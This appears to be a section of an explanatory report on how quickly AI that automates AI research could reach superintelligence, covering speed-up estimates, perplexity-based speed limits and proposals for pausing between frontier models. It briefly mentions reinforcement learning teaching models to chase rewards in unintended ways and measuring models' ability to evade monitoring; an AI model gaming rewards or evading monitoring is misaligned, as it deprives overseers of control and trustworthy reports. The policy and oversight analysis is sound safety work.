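By Amdahl's law, if AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, the work takes 1 − *f* + *f*/*s* times as long as before. Going from 10 to 100 times human speed saves only about two weeks here, because thinking already takes up little of the total time. Halving the number of experiments by choosing them better saves two months. An AI with good judgement about what to test would therefore shorten the gap more than one that only thinks faster.

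The argument for a sudden jump depends on what happens over several advances. The next table shows how many months each advance would take if each one doubled the speed at which AI does research.

| Assumption | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the work speeds up | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Six months of each advance never speed up | 12 | 9 | 7.5 | 6.75 | 6.4 |
| All of the work speeds up, but each advance needs twice as much of it | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

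In the first row, even an endless series of advances would fit into 24 months. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth. They point out that in nature such growth normally runs into limits long before it becomes infinite, but they do not know where those limits are for AI research. The third row shows that faster research may not mean faster progress, because easy discoveries run out and the remaining ones take more effort.

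Computing power also depends on things that an AI researcher cannot easily speed up. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a given sum buys grows about 1.5 times a year, spending on chips grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms triple what the same chips can do. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 each year. If AI doubled the pace of work on algorithms alone, the yearly gain from algorithms would rise from threefold to ninefold. The wait for the next tenfold increase in effective computing power would then fall from about 11 months to about eight.

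### How much faster has AI research become?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, investigated the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic in 2026. It concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI's work on AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's team had not expected a substantial effect, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

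Anthropic's own measurements show that from August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and took part in more than 90%, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). If that 26% of the work takes 26% of the time, finishing it instantly would make the whole process only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from work that people lead with Claude's help, or from causes other than AI.

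METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for the length of the gap. Outside tests are also becoming less informative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities AI research requires are getting harder to measure in public models.

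Forecasts of what comes next have short timelines. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks 2027 could bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining. He argues in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this happened in mathematics, where one improved model suddenly began to solve problems people had worked on for years. Deep learning researchers have also overlooked simple ideas for years, so many may remain to be found.

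The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing because, as Pachocki concedes, deep learning depends more on experiments. He also attributes OpenAI's rapid pretraining progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. But he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

### The case for a long gap

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take automated AI research seriously but think most tests of it measure the wrong thing. The tests use tasks whose success is easy to verify, and AI has improved very quickly on these. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between such tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

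AI research includes some tasks that are easy to score and others that are hard to score. A computer can measure whether a new program trains a model faster, so an agent can try thousands of versions and keep the best. A decision about which line of research to pursue for the next year is much harder to score. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, and testing it there can take months on thousands of chips. AI research is therefore probably easier to automate than biology but harder than mathematics.

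Computing power may be less of an obstacle to superintelligence than it looked. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders had assumed the number was much higher. If better methods can replace that much computing, an AI that is good at finding them could make progress without waiting for new data centres, although it would still need computers to test its ideas.

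Uneven ability could also delay superintelligence, since a system that proves great theorems but miscounts coffee mugs isn't superintelligent. It would do so mainly if AI remains bad at AI research, because an AI that became superhuman at AI research early could help fix its other weaknesses.

Genewein and colleagues discuss a less familiar obstacle, based on an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. People take in and give out information slowly, so they have to form compact general ideas. A machine that can process whole libraries in full detail has less need for such ideas and may never learn to form them. This would matter most for discoveries that need a new concept, as general relativity did. Models trained on human writing pick up human concepts, but nobody knows if that is enough to invent new ones.

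Other factors limit what even a very intelligent AI can do for the world. In defining powerful AI, Amodei warns that the physical world may respond too slowly for it. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he also listed missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and customs, and physics itself. He still predicted that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, about ten times the normal pace. That speedup is modest given that he was describing millions of AI geniuses, each thinking at least ten times as fast as a person.

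In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected far slower effects. They argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would take decades to transform the economy, because new methods, useful products and widespread adoption each move at a different speed. They could be right even if superintelligence arrives soon, since an invention can exist for years before most organisations change how they work. Kapoor and colleagues also want people to treat such delays as problems to solve. For example, if clinical trials hold up new medicines, researchers can ask which parts of a trial a computer simulation could replace.

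### Perplexity as a speed limit

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed a way for companies to slow down together. Developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a stated goal in understanding and monitoring AI. Eight days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for adjustable limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

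Pachocki reports log-perplexity, the average penalty per token before conversion into perplexity. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, which means it typically gave the correct next token a 37% chance. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%), and the model that began producing major results in mathematics scored about 0.76 (47%). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 (about 50%), but doesn't know what they will be.

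These small differences are a reason for caution, since nobody knew beforehand which abilities would come with which score. They also make it hard to choose a limit, because a government or company could not say what the limit would prevent. The figures measure how well the models predict OpenAI's internal code, so they provide little direct evidence of how well a model has absorbed the rest of the internet.

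Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and agreed that companies should share such data, but argued that pretraining scores are a poor basis for a limit because they leave out the effect of reinforcement learning. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's models, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column below is a score that combines many benchmarks.

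| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that pretraining scores tend to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

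Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure. For instance, a developer might leave text that resembles the test out of the training data, so that the model scores worse without being much less capable. A limit could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase rewards in ways its developers did not intend. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also objects that companies could use the time at the limit to find better training methods.

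Pachocki himself had listed several weaknesses, including that the measure omits reasoning and that companies using different test data are hard to compare. The comparison problem can be partly fixed. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, divided into the same tokens, and reported 0.819. For companies that divide text differently, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested measuring the penalty per byte instead of per token.

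Text prediction scores also leave out reasoning, which is a more serious problem. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its combined index of benchmarks rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, as reasoning models arrived. For much of that period, anyone judging by text prediction would have thought progress had nearly stopped when it had sped up.

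Text prediction and ability improved together in 2026. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's unreleased November model had a much better pretraining score and a much higher capability score than its predecessors. This fits Pachocki's view that better prediction makes new abilities possible, but companies were improving everything else at the same time. They could test his view by giving an older and a newer pretrained model the same reinforcement learning and comparing the results. Until somebody publishes such a test, a sharp improvement in text prediction is a good warning that new abilities may follow, but they could also appear when the prediction score is flat.

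### Measuring and slowing the loop itself

Kaplan would combine measures of capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last measure is most relevant to the gap before superintelligence. He also supports putting outside auditors inside AI companies, because the public often cannot use the most capable models.

Amodei wants to slow the process directly. He says AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic has therefore promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to build the next, and Amodei wants a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would add little to an advance that takes a year. But if advances began to take weeks, as in the first row of the earlier table, the wait would make each one take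 at least three months.

Anthropic's own rule exempts safety research. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what qualifies and that nobody outside can check. Under Amodei's proposed law, independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as its staff. They could confirm when a model finished training and what people used it for, but they would still have to judge whether an experiment made the next model safer or only more capable.
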